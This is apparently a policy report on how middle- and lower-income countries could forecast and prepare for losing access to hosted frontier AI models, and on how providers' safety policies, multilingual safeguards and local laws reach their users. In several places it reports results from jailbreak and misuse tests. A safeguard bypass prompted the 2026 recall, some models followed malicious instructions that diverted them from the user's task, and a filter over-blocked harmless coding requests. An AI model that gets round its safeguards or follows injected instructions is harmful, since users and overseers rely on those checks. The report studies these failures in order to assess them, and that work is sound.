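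For work with a fixed pass mark, a forecaster can estimate when an alternative will pass by adding its lag to the date when a frontier model first passes. Suppose a country can run only models that fit on one server, which are 12 months behind, and needs six months to test and install each one. By the drill on 29 June 2029, its fallback could handle work that frontier models first managed by the end of 2027. If developers stopped releasing weights in January 2028, the best model the country could download would match the frontier of January 2027, and the fallback would lack any abilities that frontier models gained later. Neglected languages need a separate estimate from local tests, because the index is a poor guide to how well models handle them.

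## Estimating the chance that access is withdrawn

A country's spending on a fallback should depend on how likely it is to lose hosted access and how long the loss would last. A government has forced a provider to withdraw a frontier model worldwide only once, in June 2026. That case gives a rough estimate of how likely a similar event is, but a forecast for one country needs other evidence too.

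### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

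The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter was prompted by a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding justified a recall.

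Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. It returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations approved by the government.

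Customers lost Anthropic's two newest models but kept all its older ones. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, although Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses already using the models in production had to stop mid-task. Buying through a cloud company did not protect customers, because the order bound Anthropic however they accessed the models. Most customers had no contractual remedy.

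Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which then went to the older Opus 4.8. A ministry should therefore test a restored model again before returning work to it.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

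No previous order of this kind had covered every foreigner in the world, or treated access to a running model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, never its weights or code, and considers it a stretch to call this a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible, partly because some dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, but doubts that remote use is itself an export.

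Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June to overturn the directive, and a ruling in its favor would make another such order less likely. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would make one more likely if enacted, because it would give the department explicit power over remote access.

### Other ways to lose access

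Providers decide where to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places not on its list, including China. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would also refuse service to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese company's Kenyan subsidiary can therefore lose access even though Kenya is a supported country. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the United States may further limit service to China-linked customers, and that Beijing may restrict access to American models in response.

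The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have made access depend on a country's relations with the United States. It capped chip exports and was the first rule to control the weights of closed models, though only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe three tiers: eighteen close allies with preferential access, countries under arms embargoes with almost none, and everyone else. No middle- or lower-income country was among the eighteen.

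The weight controls would have limited where a provider could install a model, but not who could use it through an API. They might also have missed some leading models, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is below the threshold. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, but the 2018 act remained in force, and the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic a year later.

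A government can also block access to a new model before most customers get it. In April 2026, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access to an earlier Mythos model from about 50 organisations to 120, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. A Singaporean minister then told parliament not to assume that the country would always get early access to frontier models. In late June, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, at the administration's request.

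Providers can also delay releases themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Customers keep the models they already use during such delays, so forecasters should add the delays to the capability lag instead of counting them as withdrawals.

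Congress is considering a broader power. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Such an order could affect foreign customers even if their governments had no dispute with Washington.

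Price rises and model retirements are much more common than sudden losses of access. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its new tier, twice the price of Opus, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A ministry with a fixed budget that had to move up from Opus could buy only half as much output. Some retirements are almost certain over three years, so a country should budget for them and count only sudden losses in its withdrawal forecast.

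### Limits on open weights

Weights that a country already holds cannot be withdrawn, but developers could stop releasing new open models. A developer may decide that it can earn more by keeping its best models closed. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, so if those companies or the Chinese government changed policy, nearly every country that relies on open models would be affected.

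Compliance Week argues that China could control the release of finished models with a few additions to rules it published in 2023. It may decide soon whether to do so. In June, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai predicted that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. One ChinaTalk contributor expects less upheaval than in the United States, because a model that can attack software can also find and fix flaws in software. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing could still change course, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

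The United States could also restrict Chinese models. When reports in July suggested that it might, a group representing 179 founders and companies and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta objected. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with those models, lobbied on the other side that week. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

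Such a ban would not apply to a Kenyan ministry's own server. But a wider ban could lead American cloud providers to stop hosting the models, or require Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that severe restrictions on open weights would deepen dependence on foreign cloud providers and push demand towards suppliers outside Western regulation.

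Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store model weights locally and keep enough hardware to run them. A stored model keeps working, but it falls further behind the frontier every year.

### A probability from one event

By December 2026, customers had had about 3.75 years of commercial access to frontier models, counting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. One worldwide withdrawal in that time is a rate of 0.27 a year. If withdrawals happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next three years is

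1 − e^(−3 ÷ 3.75) ≈ 55%.

This treats the rate as known, although a single event is consistent with a wide range of rates. A better method averages over that range, starting from a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known in advance. For event counts, the prior has the effect of adding half an event to the record. After n events in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

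1 − (T ÷ (T + t))^(n + 0.5).

With one event in 3.75 years, this gives 1 − (3.75 ÷ 6.75)^1.5, or about 59%. The result depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as an event.

| Record used | Chance of at least one more in three years |
|---|---|
| One event since March 2023 | 59% |
| One event since June 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 | 43% |
| Three events since March 2023, adding the White House's block on wider Mythos access and the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% |

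The last row measures something different because it counts refusals to release as well as withdrawals. When events are rare, the prior strongly affects the estimates. No government has banned the publication of frontier-class weights since Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, yet the formula gives a 27% chance of a ban within three years. That figure comes entirely from the half-event in the prior, so it is only a placeholder until a forecaster has better evidence.

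The formula also assumes a constant rate of withdrawal. The rate may have risen because officials now have a tested way to withdraw a model. But the executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government vetting of up to 30 days before release, which could lower the rate by catching problems before anyone depends on a model.

The 59% is not the chance that a particular country will suffer a long cut-off. The June withdrawal affected two models from one company for less than three weeks, and a ministry using Opus 4.8 would have kept its access.

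The length of a withdrawal needs a separate estimate. On 18 June, while the models were offline, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave 22 July as the median date for Fable 5's return, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027. It gave a 15% chance that no model of that class would be available on 21 May 2027. Fable 5 returned three weeks before the median date, within the 80% range.

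If 15% of withdrawals lasted that long, the chance of at least one long withdrawal in three years would equal the chance of at least one withdrawal of any length in 0.45 years, which is 1 − (3.75 ÷ 4.2)^1.5, or about 16%. That is probably too high, given how quickly the only real case ended. It is also the chance of losing one company's newest models everywhere, not of losing every American service in one country.

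### Cut-offs aimed at one country

Sanctions and cloud suspensions are a better guide to the risk for a single country. In October 2019, Adobe told Venezuelan customers that it would close their accounts to comply with a US executive order, but before the deadline it obtained a licence to continue serving them. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, AWS stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus. American sanctions on Russia now also cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

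Suppose a forecaster counts Venezuela, Russia and Belarus as three events between 2016 and 2025. This is generous, since Adobe never closed the Venezuelan accounts and AWS kept its existing customers. There are roughly 130 middle- and lower-income countries besides China, so the decade contains about 1,300 country-years. The formula gives

1 − (1,300 ÷ 1,303)^3.5 ≈ 0.8%

for an average country over three years.

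Few countries face the average risk, because all three countries that lost access already faced American sanctions or had become involved in a war. If 15 of the 130 countries were in a comparable dispute with Washington in a typical year, three events in 150 country-years give a three-year risk of about 7% for a country in that position. The other countries had no events in 1,150 country-years, which gives a risk of about 0.1%. The figure of 15 is a guess, but any reasonable number would leave a large gap between the groups. A forecaster should start by deciding which group a country will probably be in by 2029.

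A single organisation can lose service even if its country is on good terms with the United States. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The estimated chance of losing access should therefore be higher for a state company with Russian or Chinese shareholders than for a tax authority in the same country.

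Counting only completed cut-offs also understates the pressure a supplier state can apply, because a government may concede before it loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Chatham House describes this kind of alignment as a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. It advises governments to get the conditions for suspension in writing, set aside funds, and agree terms with an alternative supplier in advance.

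### Whether lost revenue prevents withdrawal

Providers want to keep their foreign customers, and the US government wants other countries to use American AI. CEPA, a think tank, says that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers after the June ban. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

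These costs did not prevent the June directive, but they may have shortened it. Three days into the ban, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A short ban also cost Anthropic fairly little. FutureSearch left its median forecast of the company's annualised revenue for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion. It cut its estimate of the chance of a stock market listing before 21 May 2027 from 88% to 78%, but Anthropic still priced its shares in November.

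The revenue argument is weakest for small and poor countries. A country that spent $50 million a year with Anthropic would account for about 0.05% of that forecast revenue. India is a far more important market than Togo. Togo is protected mainly because Washington has little reason to cut it off, but a coup, a war or a deal with a sanctioned state could change that.

A future ban could also be easier to sustain. In June, American customers lost access too, so they had their own reasons to complain. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If providers build reliable checks, the government could block foreigners without cutting off Americans, which would reduce domestic pressure to lift the ban.

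Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that June was an aberration and reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) already suggests that the United States and its partners formalise controls on access to running models, because controls on chips alone are leaking. What happened in June is therefore better evidence that commercial interests shorten a worldwide ban than that they prevent one.

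### Why models, chips and cloud can fail together

Suppose a country has a 2% chance of losing American models over three years, a 1% chance of losing American cloud services and a 4% chance of being refused new chips. If these risks were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.04, or one in 125,000. But if each figure includes the same 0.5% chance of sanctions that cut off all three at once, the chance of all three is at least one in 200, which is 625 times higher.

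The three layers are linked because the United States controls them all. Lawfare notes that this is true even when a local company runs the data centre. Which layers a country loses depends on why Washington acts. The June order was about the safety of particular models and did not restrict cloud services or chip sales, whereas sanctions against a country can affect everything American companies sell there.

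| Event | American hosted models | American cloud | New American chips | Backup that would still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety order on one company's newest models | Those models stop | Keeps running | Still on sale | An older model or another American provider |
| Broad American sanctions on the country | Stop | Stops, perhaps gradually | Refused | Open weights on servers already in the country, or a Chinese provider |
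| American restrictions on Chinese open models | Keep running | May stop hosting those models | Still on sale | Stored weights on the country's own servers |
| Chinese limits on publishing weights | Keep running | Keeps running | Still on sale | Copies already downloaded, or American hosted models |

A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of each event first and then work out which services it would stop. Accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI give good protection against a repeat of June, but almost none against sanctions. Plans to buy hardware after a cut-off, like the invented tax authority's nine-month plan for new servers, could also fail under sanctions.

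## Whose safety policies reach users

Providers and their governments rarely withdraw a model from users abroad, the most drastic step they can take. The provider's safety policies, its rules on what a model may do or say, apply to every request. OpenAI decides when ChatGPT shows a Nigerian user a crisis line and how it treats an Indonesian 15-year-old. A country that runs its own model must make and carry out those decisions itself.

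### Four carriers of safety policy

*Contract terms* set out what customers may do. In *Perlindungan Kuat untuk Keselamatan Remaja*, an Indonesian-language summary of its rules for adults and teenagers, OpenAI tells all users and developers to follow its usage policies. A provider can close the accounts of those who don't. An open-weight model comes with a licence instead, such as the custom one TechInformed describes for Kimi K3.

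The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and to answer others carefully. This *trained behaviour* is part of the weights, so every copy of them includes it.

*Filters and account monitoring* work outside the model. A filter is a program that checks requests or answers and can block them. Monitoring looks across an account's activity for patterns that no single request would reveal. Both run on the provider's machines, so a country doesn't get them by downloading the weights.

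*Public law* binds the companies and people involved. It can require a provider to train, filter or report in a certain way, or forbid a service.

Customers who stay with the same provider can still lose some of this protection if they use its API instead of its consumer website. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 30 suicide-related questions. They asked each question 100 times through the website and 100 times through an API. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the website. For questions at the second-highest level of risk, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

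The count of direct answers includes replies that gave a suicidal person good advice, so a direct answer is not always a bad one. The API tests also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer normally adds, so a careful developer would probably see a smaller gap. Gemini was an exception, answering directly slightly more often on its website across all the questions. Still, if a Kenyan health ministry builds a chatbot on an API, its users may not get the protections of the provider's own app.

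| Route | Contract terms | Trained behaviour | Filters and monitoring | Public law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Provider sets and changes them | Provider controls it | Provider runs them | The provider's home government and the user's both have a say |
| Local product built on an API | Provider binds the local developer | Provider controls it | Provider may watch the account; the local developer adds the rest | Same, and local law also binds the developer |
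| Foreign open-weight model, unmodified | Licence still applies | Survives unchanged | None until the operator adds them | Mainly the law where the model runs |
| Adapted model | Base model's licence still applies | Survives in part; the local team can change it | None until the operator adds them | Mainly the law where the model runs |
| Domestic model | The country writes its own | The country's developers control it | The country builds them | Domestic law |

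Model developers also differ in how much of the safety work they leave to those who build on their models. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), which compares the labs' policies as of February, Google's Gemini redirects users to crisis resources when it flags a high probability of self-harm. For Llama, Meta offers developers a separate model, Llama Guard, that can classify requests involving self-harm, but leaves blocking the response to them.

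### Following a crisis message to Lagos and Jakarta

Suppose a man in Lagos tells ChatGPT that he feels hopeless. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says that users may see a short message such as "Help is available" when the company's systems detect possible distress. The helplines depend on the user's location and come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains an international directory. OpenAI therefore decides what counts as distress, and the choice of which numbers to list is ThroughLine's.

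Find Helpline, ThroughLine's public directory, gives an idea of what he could find. *Helplines in Nigeria* lists six services, but two are for children and parents and one is for women and girls. That leaves three for an adult man, two of which run 24 hours a day. A user in Jakarta would find fewer options, because *Helplines in Indonesia* lists only one suicide hotline for a country of more than 280 million people. Both lists may have changed since ThroughLine compiled them.

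Whether a Nigerian or Indonesian has a helpline to call depends on local charities and health ministries, and a better model can't change that. ThroughLine provides helplines in over 130 countries and attributes the gaps elsewhere to small populations, lack of money and expertise, and cultural or legal obstacles. It counts up to 52 countries with legal restrictions on suicide.

If the Nigerian government replaced ChatGPT with an open-weight model on its own servers, users would lose OpenAI's detection system and ThroughLine's directory. The model might still suggest a helpline from its training data, quite possibly an American one. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the mental-health chatbots researchers tested gave American emergency numbers at first, and only just over half gave the right number even after the researchers stated their location.

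A developer can replace the directory in an afternoon by putting six Nigerian numbers in the system prompt, then check them every month. Detecting distress in Hausa or Yoruba is much harder and requires test messages and native speakers.

### Estimating how many people one change reaches

A provider's policy reaches roughly

working-age population × share of people who use AI × the provider's share of those users.

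The working-age population of the Global South can be estimated from Microsoft's figures for AI use in late 2025, which were 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North, 14.1% in the South and 16.3% worldwide. These figures imply that about 79% of the world's working-age people live in the South, or 4.2 billion of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. A share that large must include China, which OpenAI does not serve. Subtracting China's roughly one billion working-age people leaves 3.2 billion.

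| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people in the Global South, excluding China | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Share who use AI | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| OpenAI's share of those users | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People reached | 154 million | 307 million | 640 million |

The middle rate of AI use is close to Microsoft's latest figure for the Global South. The low rate allows for less use outside China, and the high rate allows for phone users Microsoft may be missing. OpenAI's shares of users are guesses. Many people use more than one chatbot, so the companies' shares can add up to more than 100%, and several companies' policies can apply to the same person.

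A change OpenAI made to ChatGPT on 18 August 2026 shows how a provider's safety policies reach users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with stricter rules on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. The model is also not supposed to use romantic language with teenagers or encourage emotional dependence. ChatGPT automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

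Roughly half a billion people aged 13 to 17 live in the Global South outside China. If they use AI at the same rates as adults, the change reached about 48 million of them (range 24 million to 100 million). No parliament in those countries voted on the change, though it probably made many of the teenagers safer.

The software also mistakes some adults for teenagers. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals the software uses, such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they log on. If it misjudged 1% of the adults in the middle estimate, about 3 million people would get the teenage version. An adult can correct the error by submitting a selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, to a company called Persona. Someone without a suitable document or a working camera could find that hard.

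These figures are upper limits on how many people a policy protects, because it may work less well for some of them. If 30% of the 307 million users write in languages in which a safeguard works half as often, the effective reach is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 85% of the total, or 261 million people.

### Whether safeguards hold in other languages

Safeguards are usually weaker outside English, but estimates of the gap vary widely. *LSR* (2026) compares how often models refuse matching harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The models refused about 90% of the English requests and 35% to 55% of those in the other languages.

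A joint test by government institutes found a much smaller gap. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards). Human markers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of answers passed for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of English.

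The choice of prompts probably explains much of the contrast. Vij and colleagues mixed harmless prompts with dangerous ones, while *LSR* used only dangerous ones. If half the prompts are harmless and the model handles them all well, a 40-point fall in refusals of the dangerous ones lowers the overall score by only 20 points. Averages also hide the worst cases. At least one of the two models passed only about half the jailbreaking prompts in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, and in some categories the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 points.

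English was not always the safest language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

Some of the measured gap may come from the measuring tools. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests refusals in ten African languages with two automatic evaluators. The standard evaluator found few refusals in most of the languages, while one built for the project found more, perhaps partly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. Automatic judges can also make a model look safer than it is. In the joint test, the AI judge disagreed with human markers on 15.0% of Telugu answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones, most often because it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

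A model can detect that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines models' internal activity and their answers in 23 languages. A simple classifier that read the internal activity could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring above 0.85 in most languages on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models acted on this information less reliably in languages with little training text.

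This suggests that more refusal training in those languages should help, but such training can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compares Meta's standard Llama models with versions retrained to refuse in a balanced set of languages. In languages with little training text, the small model's score for correct answers was 2.67 out of 5 in the standard version and 1.71 in the retrained one. The larger model scored 4.01 and 3.31. A country that can run only small models may therefore have to give up more usefulness for the same safety.

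Refusing too often would also be a problem, though it seems rare in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) counts outright refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine, or about two answers in 3,600, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The refusal rates don't measure whether the medical advice was correct.

### Fitting local law and customs

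A perfect translation of an American or British safety test can still be wrong for the country using it. In the joint test, the Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. A model that refused would have withheld help with something legal. Graders also noted that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem rude.

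Speech law creates harder conflicts. A provider can apply one rule on sexual images everywhere, but national laws differ on pornography, insults to officials and religious offence. Applying the strictest country's law everywhere would make a model refuse requests that are lawful elsewhere, and applying the most permissive would break the law in many places. Providers can set different filters for each country, but a government could use those filters to suppress criticism.

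Election information needs its own test because registration deadlines, polling places and identity rules change between elections. An electoral commission could write 100 questions with official answers, put them to each major chatbot in every national language, and publish the errors a month before polling day. This would take a few people a couple of weeks and work equally well for hosted and locally run models.

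### What changes with open weights

American government testers have found weaker safeguards in Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious requests in a jailbreaking test, compared with 8% for the American models.

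CAISI works for a government that promotes American AI exports, and it ran the comparison under President Trump's AI Action Plan, so other countries have good reason to repeat the tests. However, the choice of questions does not easily explain so large a gap, and a ministry should not offer DeepSeek's 2025 models to the public without filters.

Evidence about the safeguards on the more capable Kimi K3 is limited. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The American models used for comparison ran without their safeguards, so the assessment can't show which company prevents misuse better.

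A model's weights can also carry political limits. In the 2025 comparison, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models. A later test by CAISI suggests that these limits depend heavily on the user's language. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

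On that evidence, a Spanish- or Arabic-speaking country would probably notice few of these limits, but a Swahili-speaking one should run its own test. The test should also include questions about the country's own politics, because questions on topics sensitive in Beijing can't show whether an American or Chinese model gives slanted answers about a Kenyan election.

Adapting a model can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, because the new training changes the same weights that produce refusals. Thomson Reuters' tuned version of Qwen, for example, lost some robustness. One project can't show how large the loss usually is, so a team should run the same safety test before and after every round of tuning.

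The choice of base model may matter more than the tuning. In the comparison of multilingual refusals, seven open models complied with between 1.16% and 37.22% of harmful requests in languages with little training text. A government could measure this compliance rate in the same week as it tests how well the candidate models handle the language.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against banning Chinese open-weight models, because a ban would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the largest American labs' prices. It recommends that Britain instead build on its credibility in testing frontier systems. The case against a ban is even stronger for poorer countries, but few of them have an institute that can do such tests.

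### What the country must supply, and what it costs

A government that runs its own model has to test it, filter its inputs and outputs, and handle whatever the filters miss. The table shows the estimated yearly cost of this work for the invented national service, which has 10 million daily users and 100 million requests a day. The number of prompts is based on the joint test, and all other figures used in the estimate are assumptions.

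| Task | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests in five languages | 700 prompts per language at $4 each to translate; four rounds of marking by two people at $1 an answer; three staff at $60,000 | $0.2 million |
| Filters | 10% more computing than the $22.2 million cluster | $2.2 million |
| Human review | One request in 10,000; 40 reviewers on duty each day and 65 employed, at $15,000 | $1.0 million |
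| Incident reporting | Five staff at $60,000 | $0.3 million |
| Total | | $3.7 million |

The total adds about 17% to the cost of running the service, or 37 cents a year for each user. Filters cost the most because they check every request. They still need much less computing than the main model, since a filter can be a smaller model that reads the text and returns only a verdict.

Tests cost almost the same whether a service has 100,000 users or 10 million, so small countries have the most to gain from sharing them. Kenya's experts have already marked the Kiswahili answers in the joint test. A single university can also contribute. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare refusals in English and Somali, and a native speaker checked the judge's decisions.

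Incident reporting is inexpensive but easy to forget. When a hosted model gives dangerous advice, the provider may hear about it from many countries at once and fix it for all of them. A ministry running its own copy hears only from its own users, so it needs a place for people to complain, someone with authority to switch off a feature, and an agreement to exchange reports with other operators of the same model. Belli lists AI safety frameworks among eight layers a state needs to control its AI, alongside chips, data and energy. Judging by the table, safety is one of the cheaper layers.

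### Which laws travel with a hosted model

Foreign law can protect users in countries that had no part in writing it. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require the largest developers to assess severe risks and document how they manage them, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Developers usually train one model for the world, so if these laws make a model safer, users in Nigeria, for example, benefit too. Nigerians can also read any safety framework a developer must publish. But when something goes wrong, the developer reports to officials in Europe, California or New York, who have no duty to protect Nigerians.

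Rules about the product can apply in some countries and not others. Panzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that age prediction reached the EU later than other places because of regional requirements. In Italy, the identity-verification service Persona may ask an adult for both a selfie and a government document. A provider that can adjust its age checks for Italy can also adjust them for Indonesia, if Indonesia gives it a reason to.

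Indonesia has shown that a middle-income government can restrict a frontier provider's chatbot. On 10 January 2026, it restricted access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make fake pornographic images. Malaysia followed the next day (Fortune, 2026). Three weeks later, Indonesia let Grok resume after X, Musk's social media company, promised to comply better with national law (The Jakarta Post, 2026). X made its promises in writing, and an Indonesian official told MARKETECH APAC that they were the start of the evaluation and that monitoring would continue.

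Indonesia has since gained a more regular tool in PP TUNAS, a child-protection regulation that can cover any online service children are likely to use, including AI chatbots. According to the Age Verification Providers Association's *Indonesia*, companies must assess their own products by 31 December 2026, and the government can set the risk level if they don't. Services rated high-risk may not give accounts to anyone under 16. The system for collecting fines is not fully working yet, so the main threat is the blocking of a feature or the whole service.

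If the ministry rated ChatGPT high-risk, OpenAI would have to close the accounts of Indonesians aged 13 to 15, even though its own policy lets them use the teenage version. Large platforms have accepted similar demands. By 10 April, TikTok had disabled 780,000 accounts held by Indonesians under 16, according to ANTARA's *TikTok complies with Indonesia's PP Tunas child online safety rule*. Compliance is harder to check. By September, companies had assessed 2,052 products and features, and the ministry had verified 60 of the assessments.

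**Brazil** took a slower legal route against Grok, beginning with recommendations. X's Brazilian subsidiary replied on 27 January that it had no technical or legal means to intervene in how the platform worked, Tech Policy Press reports. Brazilian law gives platforms some protection from liability for what users post, but officials argued that X was a co-author of the images because its own tool helped make them, according to Agência Brasil (2026).

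In February, Brazilian authorities gave X five days to stop Grok from producing deepfake images. X said it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, but the authorities checked and found that users could still make the images, TRT World reports. Figueiredo (2026), in *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*, says the evidence X submitted consisted largely of its own declarations.

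Brazil has strengthened its position since then. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that decrees in May gave the data protection agency power to assess platforms' overall conduct. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a separate child-safety law requires services with more than a million registered Brazilian children and teenagers to publish reports, the first by 17 September 2026. A regulator in a smaller country could use those reports to ask the same companies for figures on its own country.

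Indonesia's block on Grok got a written promise in three weeks, while the recommendations in Brazil had achieved little by February. But two cases are weak evidence, and neither government published an independent measurement of Grok before and after. Blocking Grok also did Indonesia little harm because no essential service relied on it. A government whose hospitals and tax offices use one provider's models would disrupt those services by cutting that provider off. A high fallback share therefore gives a regulator more bargaining power, as well as protecting the country if a provider withdraws.

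### Does concentration make users safer?

People who favour a few large providers argue first that good safeguards spread quickly. The teenage version of ChatGPT supports this argument, since one decision in August reached tens of millions of young people in poorer countries. If each country had its own chatbot, each would have had to design, test and pay for a similar change. The Wroclaw researchers found nearly half of the mental-health chatbots they tested completely inadequate, which suggests that many small developers would handle such safeguards badly.

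Opponents reply that mistakes spread just as quickly. A fault in age prediction would affect adults in dozens of countries on the same day, and if a model often fails to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, that weakness is present for every Hausa speaker who uses it. A large provider can also correct a mistake everywhere at once, but it is less likely to notice one in a language it rarely tests. Having a variety of systems offers some protection, because two built independently are unlikely to fail on exactly the same requests.

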